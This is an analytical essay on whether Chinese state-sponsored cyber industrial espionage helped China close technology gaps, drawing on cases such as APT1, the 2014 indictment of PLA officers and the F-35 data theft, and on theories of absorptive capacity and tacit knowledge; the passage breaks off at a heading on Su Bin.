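# Did cyber-enabled industrial espionage let China close technology gaps?

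## The intrusions, and what it means to close a technology gap

Cyber-enabled industrial espionage is the theft of technical or business secrets through computer intrusion, by or for a state, to benefit its firms or arms makers. Since the early 2000s, American officials, prosecutors and security companies have traced many such intrusions to hackers working for the Chinese state. The victims include aircraft, nuclear, solar, oil and software companies. Over the same years, China rose from well behind in many technologies to near the front in several. Many people in Washington infer that the intrusions explain much of this rise.

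General Keith Alexander, who then led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command, gave that inference its best-known phrase. In July 2012 he told the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that hacking had brought about "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". Raw Story (2012) reported that the numbers behind the remark came from antivirus vendors. They included $250 billion a year in intellectual property stolen from American companies, plus the worldwide costs of cybercrime and clean-up. None of these figures was specific to China. In the same talk, according to Garamone (2012), in *NSA chief discusses challenges, opportunities of cyberworld*, Alexander said that no one can really tell whether an attack from a given country comes from its government, a gang or a lone hacker. By May 2013 he was using the phrase for stolen intellectual property alone,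 as Carrier Management (2013) reported. He later blamed the theft on China by name, in the interview behind Fox Business' *Chinese theft of US intellectual property 'greatest transfer of wealth' in history*.

The word "transfer" implies that one party gained what another lost, but the vendors were estimating what victims lost or spent. Money that an American firm spends on rebuilding its servers does not go to a Chinese firm, and a company still has its blueprints after someone copies them. Even a good estimate of the victims' losses therefore doesn't measure how much the thief gained.

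People still make this claim. In June, witnesses told a House committee that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). Two months earlier, Lin (2026), the head of a cyber company, testified in *Taking a Bigger Byte* that stolen engineering files, test data and supplier records "compress Chinese development cycles". Lin's claim is more careful than Alexander's because it concerns time saved, but Lin did not say how much.

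Sceptics argued early on that copied data is not yet technology. Espionage "does not translate simply into innovation", wrote Lindsay and Cheung (2015) in *From Exploitation to Innovation*. They divided the process into acquisition, absorption and application: someone has to get the data, an institution has to make sense of it, and a firm or an army has to turn it into something that beats a competitor. Value can be lost at each step. In the Belfer Center's *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, also from 2015, Lindsay added that China struggled to turn even legitimately obtained foreign data into an advantage, let alone petabytes of stolen files. Economists would say that it lacked absorptive capacity, the laboratories, skilled people and experience needed to use outside knowledge. A published reply, *Correspondence* (2015), argued that he underrated the weakness of American civilian networks,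 but that weakness affects how much hackers could take more than what China could make of it. Chinese industry has advanced a good deal since then, which counts against the stronger forms of this scepticism but does not show that stolen data caused the advance.

### The Chinese organisations

Before 2015, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was the main collector. Its signals-intelligence arm, the Third Department of the General Staff (3PLA), ran cyber espionage, while the Fourth Department handled electronic warfare and network attack. Unit 61398, a part of 3PLA based in Shanghai, became widely known as APT1 after a security firm exposed it in 2013, and the United States indicted five of its officers the following year.

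At the end of 2015 the army folded both departments into a new Strategic Support Force, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, took over most cyber espionage abroad. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities*, citing testimony by the analyst Adam Kozy, gives several reasons for the handover: the ministry was technically better, the army's exposures had been embarrassing, its units needed time to merge, and the change gave Beijing a way out in its talks with Washington. In those talks, in September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal intellectual property by computer for commercial advantage. The security firm FireEye found that compromises by Chinese state-backed groups fell from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by mid-2016. But *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*,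 from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, relates that the cyber-policy scholar Adam Segal warned that the hackers might only have become stealthier. Later indictments described campaigns that ran until 2018. In April 2024, according to CSIS's *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight*, the army dissolved the Strategic Support Force and put a new Cyberspace Force directly under the Central Military Commission, the top military command.

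The MSS works through provincial departments and contractors. Its Jiangsu department targeted American aerospace technology. Its Hainan department, according to the US, used university staff to recruit hackers, as well as linguists who could interpret the stolen material, which suggests that someone there recognized the absorption problem. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged twelve contract hackers and police officers, including employees of the company i-Soon. CyberScoop reported that i-Soon allegedly billed Chinese security agencies $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and sometimes hacked victims on its own initiative. Lin described hackers in these cases selling the same stolen material to several state customers. This makes it harder to estimate how much China benefited, because when a contractor steals a file before finding a buyer, its presence in a government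 database is poor evidence that an engineer ever wanted it.

China denies all this. In August 2026, after American authorities seized internet domains that they tied to Chinese state hackers, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the accusation lacked factual evidence and called the United States "the world's biggest hacking and surveillance empire". Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) reported that he cited an alleged NSA operation against China's National Time Service Center.

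The counter-charge has some merit. CNN's *NSA is world's best hacker thief, says former director* (2016) quotes Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, as saying, "We steal other people's stuff in the cyber domain." The United States has argued that its agencies spy for security and do not pass secrets to American companies to enrich them, a rule Obama wrote into a 2014 directive. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology as legitimate intelligence targets. China's Commerce Ministry replied, in Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), that the country's breakthroughs in those fields were "the fruits of the dedicated efforts of Chinese researchers and enterprises".

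A month later David Cohen, a former holder of Ellis's post, argued in *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026) that Washington should drop the ban and share what it steals with American firms. He pointed to 224 recorded incidents of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. His proposal assumes that stolen secrets help the firms that receive them, which an incident count cannot show. The ministry's opposing answer assumes that China used either its own effort or foreign secrets, but a country could easily use both. Cohen's proposal would also require officials to choose which companies get the secrets, as China's agencies have presumably had to do. Peter Chase, a former American diplomat, objected that this choice could become a mess, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) in *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术*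 (2026).

### Policy and channels

Foreign technology has been part of official Chinese planning for decades. ITIF traces this from the 863 Program of 1986 through a long-term science plan in 2006 to Made in China 2025, which named ten sectors for breakthroughs. For much of that time, China was better at buying technology than at learning from it. Long Guoqiang, of a research centre under China's cabinet, complained that the country imported technology without working to absorb it. A popular saying described a cycle of importing, falling behind, and importing again. Matt Brazil (2025), in *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition*, dates the change to the five-year plans for 2011–2015 and 2016–2020, which stressed "re-innovation", meaning importing a technology, mastering it, and then improving on it. So a Chinese official also raised the sceptics' point about absorption,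 and Beijing adopted a policy to fix the problem.

Hacking is one of several ways in, and the others bring different things with them.

- Insiders. An employee carries secrets out, with no need for a hacker. Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, photographed her computer screen to get round the company's security and take the formulas for a can coating. Some insiders also open the door for hackers, which blurs the line.
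- Hiring. A firm or a state programme recruits people for what they know. By 2003 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had hired about 100 employees away from its Taiwanese rival TSMC.
- Licensing and joint ventures. A foreign company hands over designs, and often training, for fees or access to the Chinese market. The aircraft maker McDonnell let Chinese factories build ever larger pieces of the airliners China bought, and Chinese fighters then began to appear with better-made fuselages and aluminium skins.
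- Purchase. China's Tianhe-1 supercomputer ran on thousands of American processors that its builders bought. Where export controls forbid a sale, buyers have smuggled goods or falsified the end-user.
- Open publication. Papers, patents and open-source software are there for anyone who can understand them.

Most of this is legal. The Cipher Brief's *The Long Arm of China's Security Services* observes that intelligence agencies concentrate on the illicit techniques, whereas China mainly uses kinds of contracts long familiar in the world market for ideas. An intrusion yields files, while a hired engineer or a foreign partner's instructor also brings tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody wrote down. Because China used all the channels at once, often for the same technology, an observer cannot tell from a Chinese product alone how a foreign idea got into it.

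### Measuring a gap

A technology gap is the distance by which one country trails another in a given technology. There are four common ways to measure it.

The simplest measure of a technology gap is time in years. If a country starts making in 2025 what the leader first made in 2010, it is 15 years behind. The gap for a single aircraft can differ depending on whether the milestone is a prototype's flight, a squadron in service or full-rate production.

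A technology gap can be measured by comparing products' performance, such as an engine's thrust or a chip's speed, but the result may depend on whether one compares components or whole systems. Matt Brazil writes that the Tianhe-3 supercomputer appears to use Chinese chips one or two generations behind the best, yet the whole machine competes with the fastest American ones.

A cost gap is the difference in what each side pays for the same result. A firm can match a rival's product and still lose money on every unit because it scraps more parts or needs more hours of work.

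Productivity is output per worker, or total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Because it covers a whole industry or economy, it picks up small benefits spread over many firms that the other measures miss, but the effect of a single stolen design will be too small to detect.

Theft can change one of these without changing the others. A stolen test report might cut a company's costs by sparing it some failed experiments, but the product might still come out in the same year and perform the same.

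### The counterfactual

Suppose that in 2005 a country could make what the leader had made in 1985, and that in 2025 it can make what the leader made in 2015. The gap has narrowed from 20 years to 10. If the country's hackers stole a great deal from the leader between 2005 and 2025, did the theft cause the gap to narrow?

Nothing so far shows that cyber-enabled theft let China close technology gaps. China also built laboratories, bought licences, hired engineers and learned from its own mistakes, and the leading country may have slowed down. The effect of the theft is the difference between the actual gap in 2025 and the gap there would have been without it. Nobody can observe that counterfactual gap.

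| Gap in 2025 without the theft | Payoff of the theft | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | −1 year | Copying drew effort away from better work |
| 10 years | none | Other means would have closed the gap just as far |
| 12 years | 2 years | Theft accounts for a fifth of the catching up |
| 18 years | 8 years | Theft accounts for most of it |
| 22 years | 12 years | Without theft the country would have fallen further behind |

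All five rows are consistent with the same observed history. The first row is more plausible than it looks, since Lindsay and Cheung warned that relying too much on espionage might hold China back.

Credit is harder still to divide when the channels help each other. Suppose the gap would now be 18 years with neither theft nor hired engineers, 17 with theft alone and 15 with hiring alone, and is 10 with both. Removing the theft would widen the gap by five years, and removing the hiring would widen it by seven. Those effects add up to twelve years, although the two channels together closed the gap by only eight. So a statement like "theft was 60 per cent of it" may have no definite meaning. One can still ask what would have happened without the theft, provided one allows for substitutes, because a government that could not steal a design might have paid for a licence or put more money into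 its own laboratories.

Researchers can roughly estimate how much theft helped by comparing industries that spies stole from heavily with industries they left alone. But Chinese hackers have tended to target the fields that state plans favoured, which also received subsidies and talent. Those fields would probably have advanced faster than the rest even without theft, so a simple comparison would overstate its effect.

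Evidence on espionage can show what spies took, whether anyone used it, or what changed as a result. Court records and forensic reports are best at showing what was taken, because investigators can often list the files that left a network but usually can't trace them further. In intelligence cases, such as the theft of US government personnel files, a state can use the information without building anything, so researchers have to look for a changed decision. Comparing a Chinese fighter with an American one can suggest that its designers used stolen material, if a detail matches a stolen drawing and nothing public, though engineers with the same problem may arrive at the same shape. The comparison can also show how much of the performance gap remains. Industry histories come closer to showing what would have happened without espionage, because companies leave dated records of licences, hires,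 prices and failures. Cold War archives come closest, because East Germany's spy service kept files on what its agents delivered, and economists can compare those deliveries with productivity in each industry. With AI models, outsiders have so far seen mostly evidence of what was taken and some early use, and any figure for what stolen weights would add is a forecast.

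## Theory: why stolen designs are hard to use

The belief that a latecomer can catch up cheaply by copying is much older than hacking. Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian who studied how Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain, described an "advantage of backwardness": a country that starts late can adopt machines and methods that others paid to develop. Scholars of international relations applied the idea to weapons. They argued that a copier avoids most of the research costs and the leader's dead ends, and can spend the savings on improving the product. Defense One (2026) gave a similar explanation for the appeal of American AI research to foreign adversaries, describing it as a way to close gaps without the cost and time of doing the work.

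Gilli and Gilli (2019), in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (*International Security*), argue that copying advanced weapons was once cheaper and faster than inventing them but no longer is. They contrast Germany's quick response to the British battleship Dreadnought before the First World War with China's slow progress on its J-20 stealth fighter. They say copying saves time and money only if a country can readily get the necessary laboratories, tools and skills, and can acquire the leader's know-how before the product is obsolete. They think the growing complexity of weapons has made both much harder. They do not rule out China catching up, but argue that it cannot do so for a fraction of the cost and time that the leader spent.

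### More parts and finer tolerances

In the 1930s a combat aircraft had hundreds of components. By the 1950s it had tens of thousands, and by the 2010s about 300,000. Software grew faster. The American F-4 Phantom II of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 of the 2000s had 1.7 million, and the F-35, which entered service in 2015, had 5.6 million.

Every added part can interfere with the others, and the Gillis say the number of possible faults therefore grows exponentially. Counting only pairs of parts gives slower growth, but an aircraft with 300 parts still has about 45,000 pairs, and one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, so there are far fewer actual problems. But engineers have to find out which pairs matter, and a drawing of the finished aircraft does not show the conflicts its designers removed.

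The parts must also fit more exactly, so a thief who has the right dimensions still needs a factory that can make parts that precisely. In a turbofan engine, a tenth of a millimetre can determine whether a rotating part works with the parts around it. On a stealth aircraft, three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the aircraft's low visibility to radar.

### Absorptive capacity

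The standard definition of absorptive capacity comes from the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who in 1990 described it as a firm's ability to recognise, assimilate and use outside knowledge. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A company that does its own research therefore gets the results and also becomes better at understanding what others have found.

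*The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) applies the concept of absorptive capacity to a whole country. It uses an existing distinction between potential absorptive capacity, the ability to obtain and understand outside knowledge, and realised absorptive capacity, the ability to combine that knowledge with one's own and make something. Hackers can help a country obtain knowledge, but they can do very little to help it make something with that knowledge.

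Even a licensed design can take decades to turn into a domestic product, as China found with the Rolls-Royce Spey jet engine. In 1975 the Xian Aero-Engine Company signed a licence to produce the Spey, which was nearing the end of its service life but was still a generation ahead of anything Chinese industry could build. Xian bought lathes, milling machines and test equipment, and sent 400 engineers and workers to Britain for short courses. Stolen drawings alone would not have provided this equipment or training. Even with both, China needed nearly three decades to acquire the engine and turn it into a Chinese product, the Qinling II. Western and Russian companies develop a whole new generation of military engine in less time.

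The Gillis add that a copier now needs much more capacity, and of a more specialised kind. Early carmakers could use the tools and skills of the bicycle and sewing-machine trades. Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the field. In the 1930s Germany, which had no significant aircraft industry, built one of the world's leading ones in three years. Few skills carry over so easily now. For the SR-71, a spy plane that flew at three times the speed of sound, Lockheed had to develop special fuels, sealants, paints and wiring because friction heated its body above 600°F. Shipyard workers need six to eight years to come within 10 per cent of their best productivity, and aerospace contractors can struggle when they move into warships. The Soviet Union obtained details of quiet American submarine propellers but had no milling machines accurate enough to make them.

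Wealth and general technical skill do not fill this gap by themselves. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan led the world in much of high technology and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. It developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16, with American help. Yet the F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce, according to an assessment quoted by Gilli and Gilli. Japan built only about a hundred F-2s, which would have raised the cost of each one anyway, so missing know-how explains only some of the difference.

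### Tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher who observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. In 1995 the sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied it to nuclear weapons. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories and found them relying on judgement built up over years of calculation and testing. They argued that if a generation passed without anyone designing a bomb, the skill could die out and a country might have to partly reinvent the weapon.

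The Gillis extend this to advanced weapons in general. Engineers choose among countless designs, materials and procedures, often by experience. Someone with thirty years in manufacturing may see that one detail will be easier to make than another but be unable to say why. Teams then test, fail and adjust, and much of what they learn is never written down. Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

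A government can try to hire someone who knows the technology, but this worked better when one inventor could understand all of it. Fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Clarence "Kelly" Johnson, who had directed the design of the SR-71, was sure that the F-117's shape would never fly. It could not have flown without its flight-control software, which drew on twenty years of work by other specialists. Even the best defector from such a project could bring only a fraction of what its staff collectively knew.

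The Gillis' most striking example is Fogbank, the code name of a material in American nuclear warheads. When the United States wanted to refurbish the warheads in the 1990s and 2000s, it repeatedly failed to make more Fogbank. The makers had kept few records of the process they used in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million before it succeeded.

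Fogbank is an imperfect test of how hard stolen designs are to use. The Americans lacked good records as well as experienced people, so nobody can tell how they would have done with a complete set of files, which a lucky hacker might have. The $90 million is a small sum for a major government, but the ten years matter more, since a rival that waits ten years for one material has not closed much of a gap.

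The F-22 is a second case of a country trying to copy its own technology. The United States ended production in 2011. In 2017, the Air Force estimated that a restart would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 more aircraft. The Gillis treat this as the hardest test of their theory, because the copier had the same industry as the inventor and owned all the knowledge. However, the cost of a restart includes rebuilding a production line, and the Gillis do not separate that from the cost of recovering know-how. The case is good evidence that designs alone do not produce aircraft, but weaker evidence that the designs would have saved a rival little, because the study did not compare the restart with starting from nothing.

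If the Gillis are right, the leader's advantage lasts longer than it used to. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) described this as the opposite of the usual view that the advantage of moving first is shrinking.

One of the Gillis' supporting arguments is poor, though. They say that copying is hard even in consumer markets, and cite the trouble Google and Microsoft had in matching Apple's phones and tablets. Microsoft did fail, but by 2019 Google's Android ran most of the world's smartphones. Google was a capable follower with its own software engineers, and it caught up quickly, so the Gillis need to explain why a fighter is different. They would answer that stealth and supersonic flight have few commercial uses, so consumer industry does not train anyone to build them.

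### From stolen file to finished product

*The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, examines the organisations between the hacker and the factory. The stages he and Tai Ming Cheung described (acquisition, absorption and application) make it possible to follow a stolen file through five links and see where it might get lost.

The first difficulty arises during collection, because hackers take what they can reach, which may be a folder of drawings without the test results that explain them. Contractors such as i-Soon may also take material that no engineer asked for.

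Someone then has to sort the stolen files. Lindsay's policy brief for the Belfer Center lists information overload among the main difficulties. A clerk can search for the word "turbine", but telling a useful test report from an outdated one takes someone who understands turbines, and such people are usually busy building them. Sorting therefore already requires some absorptive capacity.

A stolen drawing refers to American alloys, suppliers and standards. Besides translating the English text into Chinese, engineers have to find local equivalents or work out whether a substitute will do.

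A stolen file must also reach the right firm. Lindsay blames divisions within the bureaucracy for much of what is lost at this step. The National Interest's *Will China and America Clash in Cyberspace?* describes Chinese administration as fragmented and "hyper-competitive" beneath its authoritarian surface. Secrecy probably makes the problem worse. An intelligence service that wants to protect its access has a reason to tell engineers as little as possible about where a file came from, and engineers who don't know the source cannot ask for missing pages.

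In the last step, application, the firm has to make the product and sell it against competitors who have improved theirs in the meantime. Lindsay thought this was hardest at the most sophisticated end of the market, such as advanced fighter aircraft, where American companies dominated.

Losses compound at each step between stealing a file and using it. Suppose, for illustration, that sorting, translation, delivery and application each succeed half the time. The share of stolen files that are used is then ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 per cent. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the share rises to 41 per cent. Moderate improvements in ordinary administration could therefore increase the use of stolen data more than sixfold without better hacking.

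The 6 per cent also assumes that the links fail independently, and they probably do not. Suppose engineers requested half of the stolen files, each with a 90 per cent chance of passing each link, and hackers took the other half on speculation, each with only a 10 per cent chance. The average chance of passing each link across all the stolen files is still one half, but about 33 per cent of them get used, almost all from the requested half. Hackers who steal what engineers request therefore do much better than the 6 per cent suggests. The share of files used can also differ from the share of value gained, because a single test report can be worth more than a terabyte of email.

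Nobody has measured these rates for China. Lindsay's conclusion in the policy brief relies on the inference that because China struggled to use foreign data it got legally, it must have struggled more with stolen data. That is reasonable, since a seller, unlike a victim, usually explains the product. But sellers also hold back their best technology, which a thief can target. A company that has learned most of a process from its foreign partner may need to steal only the part the partner withheld.

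### The replies

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counter-intelligence, wrote the 2015 reply to Lindsay about the weakness of American networks. Easier collection matters more than it may seem, because if 6 per cent of stolen files are useful, stealing twice as many yields twice as many useful ones, unless the extra volume overwhelms the people who sort them.

Pu (2015), in *Article Review 38*, largely agreed with Lindsay but suggested that China might pose problems for the United States without catching up with it. A country that learns how an American radar works may be able to jam it without being able to build one. The Gillis accept that countermeasures can be very effective, but reply that they only cancel an opponent's advantage, and that a state with ambitions far from home needs carriers, submarines and fighters of its own. Both points can be true, in which case the theory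 of imitation covers only some of what a military thief might want.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, disagreed with the Gillis about the technology itself. He had earlier warned that as armed forces draw more on commercial technology, their equipment could become increasingly "lootable". He and Shahryar Pasandideh debated the Gillis in another *Correspondence* in 2019. In their original article, the Gillis had argued that a strong civilian industry does not make weapons easy to copy, because military requirements have diverged so far from civilian ones. This argument is convincing for a stealth coating but less so for a small drone with a commercial motor and camera. The Gillis concede that missiles are comparatively cheap and simple, but expect unmanned aircraft to become about as complex as manned ones.

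They judge success by whether a copier can match the performance of the best weapon in the world. But a government might be content with a worse weapon that it can afford in large numbers, and theft could help it build that weapon sooner even if the copy never equals the original.

The evidence that most challenges the early sceptics comes from Cheung, Lindsay's co-author. Cheung and colleagues agree that China was slow to learn from the technology it imported. General Zhang Aiping, who helped build China's arms industry from the 1950s to the 1980s, had called digesting such technology a "force multiplier", but the authorities only became serious about absorbing it at the end of the 1990s. Spending on this rose in the early to mid-2000s, and in July 2006 eight government agencies issued joint guidance to encourage re-innovation.

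Cheung and colleagues argue that foreign technology, and the arms industry's growing ability to absorb it, contributed more to the industry's revival than reform, investment or attention from the leadership did. They base this ranking on the history and on case studies, and do not quantify it. They count purchases and joint projects as "foreign technology" along with espionage, so their conclusion is not about theft alone. They do establish that a government can build absorptive capacity on purpose, so weak links in Lindsay's chain in the 1990s would be little evidence of weak links in the 2020s.

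Their account of how countries move from copying to invention also suggests that hacking provides only part of what a country needs. A beginner first copies a foreign product closely, later adds its own parts, and then takes foreign products apart and redesigns them with a good deal of its own research. Japanese and South Korean firms progressed this way with the help of "know-how" contracts, which gave them blueprints, access to manufacturing methods and exchanges of staff. A hacker can easily get the blueprints, but not the other two.

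### When the thief is a first-rank industrial power

The theory was developed with technologically backward copiers in mind, and China is no longer one. Lind (2024) argues in *Back to Bipolarity* that China's rise has already transformed the balance of power. This leaves open how much a country in China's position should expect to gain from stolen designs.

The Gillis argue that even a peer of the United States cannot easily copy its weapons, and their reasoning about tacit knowledge supports this. A strong aircraft industry has tacit knowledge from its own aircraft, but it would still have to find the faults in someone else's design by trial and error. Their argument about absorptive capacity is weaker when the copier is a peer. Earlier copiers failed because they lacked machine tools, wind tunnels and specialists, which a first-rank power has or can get in a few years.

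A peer can therefore use more of what it steals, but it also has less left to learn. Another rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates the combined effect. It assumes that a country's engineers know some share of the leader's 100 points of knowledge and can use that same share of whatever is new to them. At 20 per cent, they have 80 points left to learn and can use a fifth of a stolen archive, so they gain 16 points. At 50 per cent, they gain 25. At 90 per cent, they can use nearly everything, but only 10 points remain, so they gain 9. On these assumptions, theft helps most when engineers know half of what the leader knows. Real industries will not follow such a neat curve, and a gain of 9 points could still decide which of two close competitors leads.

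The kind of benefit also changes with the thief's ability. A weak thief wants complete instructions, which rarely exist, while a strong one may only want to know which approaches the leader abandoned. Such facts are easy to write down, steal and translate, and they save months of failed experiments for anyone who was about to run them. This fits Lin's claim that stolen files shorten development. A strong thief would probably have found the answer unaided, though, so the theft only saves time.

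Some steps in Lindsay's chain have also become easier since 2015. Machine translation now costs almost nothing. War on the Rocks describes how machine learning can map social and professional networks in bulk data faster than any human team, although the system still runs into friction. Those data are records about people, and engineering files are harder to judge, but the sorting problem is similar. The Gillis wrote in 2019 that machine learning could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. They were writing before language models could read a technical archive and write working software. That part of their case now looks dated, but their points about machine tools and flight testing do not depend on it.

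The protection that complexity gives also depends on how much of the product is in the stolen file. A thief with a fighter design still has to do nearly all of the manufacturing. A chemical recipe, such as those for the can coatings that Xiaorong You took from Coca-Cola, leaves less to do. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are nearly the whole product. Anyone who has them and enough suitable chips can run the model without knowing how its makers trained it, but would need know-how to train a better one.

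## Court records, forensic reports and loss estimates: what was taken

American court records and security firms' reports are more informative about acquisition than about the other two of Lindsay and Cheung's three stages, although one case also includes some sorting and translation.

### APT1

The most detailed early record is *APT1* (2013), a report by Mandiant, an American security firm that companies call in after a break-in. In 2010 Mandiant had written that there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved in the intrusions it saw. In the 2013 report, it said that APT1, the most prolific of more than 20 Chinese groups it was tracking, was based in a Chinese army unit, which it named.

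Mandiant linked the intruders to Unit 61398 by combining many small facts. Over two years it watched them log in 1,905 times to the servers they used to run their attacks. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them in China, and in 97 per cent of the sessions the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant traced the activity to four large networks in Shanghai, two of which serve Pudong, the district where the unit is based. The unit recruited English speakers with training in network operations, and Mandiant estimated that one of its buildings had room for about 2,000 people. Mandiant also found a memo online in which the state-owned company China Telecom discussed fibre-optic lines for the unit and identified it as a bureau of 3PLA.

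Mandiant acknowledged, but thought it unlikely, that a second secret organisation of Chinese speakers might be doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. A month before the report came out, China's Defence Ministry had called such accusations groundless. Mandiant may also have had a commercial motive, since it sells its services to the victims of such attacks and published the week before a big industry conference. Virus Bulletin (2013) considered this but found the report far too detailed to dismiss as a PR exercise. Mandiant also released more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as domain names and fingerprints of malicious files, which let other companies look for the same intruders in their own networks.

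Mandiant counted 141 victims in 20 industries, 115 of them in the United States. It knew when the intrusion began and ended for 91 victims, and the group kept its access to them for an average of 356 days. The longest intrusion lasted four years and ten months. Some of the other intrusions were still going on, so the true average may be higher. In the largest single theft, the group took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months.

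Mandiant extrapolated that the intruders took hundreds of terabytes in total. The intruders deleted their archives after sending them out, the victims' monitoring systems rarely recorded the theft, and ordinary use of the computers overwrote most of the remaining traces. Some victims also preferred to spend money on restoring the network rather than finding out what they had lost.

Besides system designs, the files included test results, parts lists, simulation technologies and descriptions of manufacturing processes. These records hold some of what a drawing leaves out, so they bear on the argument about tacit knowledge. The group also took price lists, negotiating positions, meeting minutes and executives' emails, which would help a buyer or a rival bidder more than an engineer.

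Mandiant found that the victims' industries included at least four of the seven "strategic emerging industries" in China's five-year plan for 2011–2015. This overlap is weak evidence that the planners chose the targets, because the victims came from 20 industries, including legal services, entertainment, and food and agriculture. A group that steals that widely will hit several of any seven high-technology industries. Mandiant judged that the group did not go through industries systematically and more likely stole from a very wide range all the time.

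Mandiant said it had no direct evidence of who received the data or how they processed it. It inferred that the operators needed industry experts to turn requests into tasks, but it did not observe any. Its one example of a possible benefit to China concerns a wholesale company. APT1 broke into the company's network in 2008 and read the email of several executives, including the chief executive, for two and a half years. During that time China negotiated a price cut of more than ten per cent on one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant acknowledged that this might be a coincidence. If it was not, this is a rare case where "transfer of wealth" is accurate, because the seller's loss went directly to the buyer, though the price cut did not close a technology gap.

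### The 2014 indictment

In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398 on 31 counts. These were the first American criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* describes the charges as part of a wider American effort to establish a norm against commercial cyber espionage. Prosecutors linked one defendant, Wang Dong, to "UglyGorilla", an online persona that Mandiant had traced the year before.

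The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* describes what the officers allegedly took from each victim.

| Victim | What the hackers allegedly took | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse (nuclear reactors) | Design specifications for pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing; senior managers' emails | It was building four reactors in China and negotiating technology transfers with a state-owned firm |
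| SolarWorld (solar panels) | Thousands of files on cash flow, costs, production lines and legal advice | It was in a trade dispute over cheap Chinese panels |
| U.S. Steel | Names and descriptions of company computers | It was in trade cases against Chinese steelmakers |
| Allegheny Technologies (metals) | Network passwords and other credentials of almost every employee | It had a joint venture and a trade dispute with the same state-owned firm |
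| United Steelworkers (a union) | Emails about strategy | It was publicly disputing Chinese trade practices |
| Alcoa (aluminium) | Thousands of emails and attachments | It had just announced a partnership with a state-owned firm |

Only the Westinghouse specifications and SolarWorld's production data are clearly about how to make something. Most of the rest would show a Chinese company what its partner or opponent was planning. The hackers could use the credentials and computer names to get further into the networks, but the Justice Department's summary does not list what, if anything, they took that way.

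The information stolen in the best-known American case of industrial espionage was mainly useful for bargaining. Such information can be very valuable to a steelmaker in a trade dispute, but it doesn't help the company make better steel. Pipe drawings were also stolen from Westinghouse, but it would be hard to separate their effect from that of the technology Westinghouse was selling to China at the same time.

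One allegation does connect the hackers to a user. Between 2006 and at least 2009, the unit allegedly assigned another of the five, Huang Zhenyu, to do programming work for a state-owned company, including work on a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. Someone at the company evidently wanted such information enough to have a system built for it. None of the five has faced trial.

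### The F-35

In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics of the F-35, then still in development. Former officials told the newspaper that the attacks seemed to come from China. Investigators could not tell exactly what the intruders had taken, because the data had been encrypted on its way out. The newspaper added that the most sensitive material, including the flight controls and sensors, was on computers with no internet connection. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, said it knew of no breach of classified information.

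More detail came out in January 2015, when the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published NSA documents from the former contractor Edward Snowden. They listed, among the things China had acquired, the number and types of modules in the aircraft's radar and detailed engine schematics, including methods of cooling the exhaust gases. The NSA evidently believed the thieves had real engineering data. However, outsiders cannot tell from a briefing slide how complete the schematics were or who in China read them.

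The official denials and the NSA's list are compatible, because American contractors hold large amounts of technical data that is unclassified but that they may not export without a licence. Such data can be very useful to a foreign engineer. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, said in the Senate in June 2013 that he was fairly confident about the protection of classified F-35 data but not at all confident about the unclassified data. He said the theft would reduce the cost and time that adversaries needed for their own designs, but gave no figure for either.

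The 2009 newspaper story also raised the possibility that the data could help an enemy defend against the F-35. An enemy could gain this advantage without closing the technology gap, as in Pu's argument.

### Su Bin

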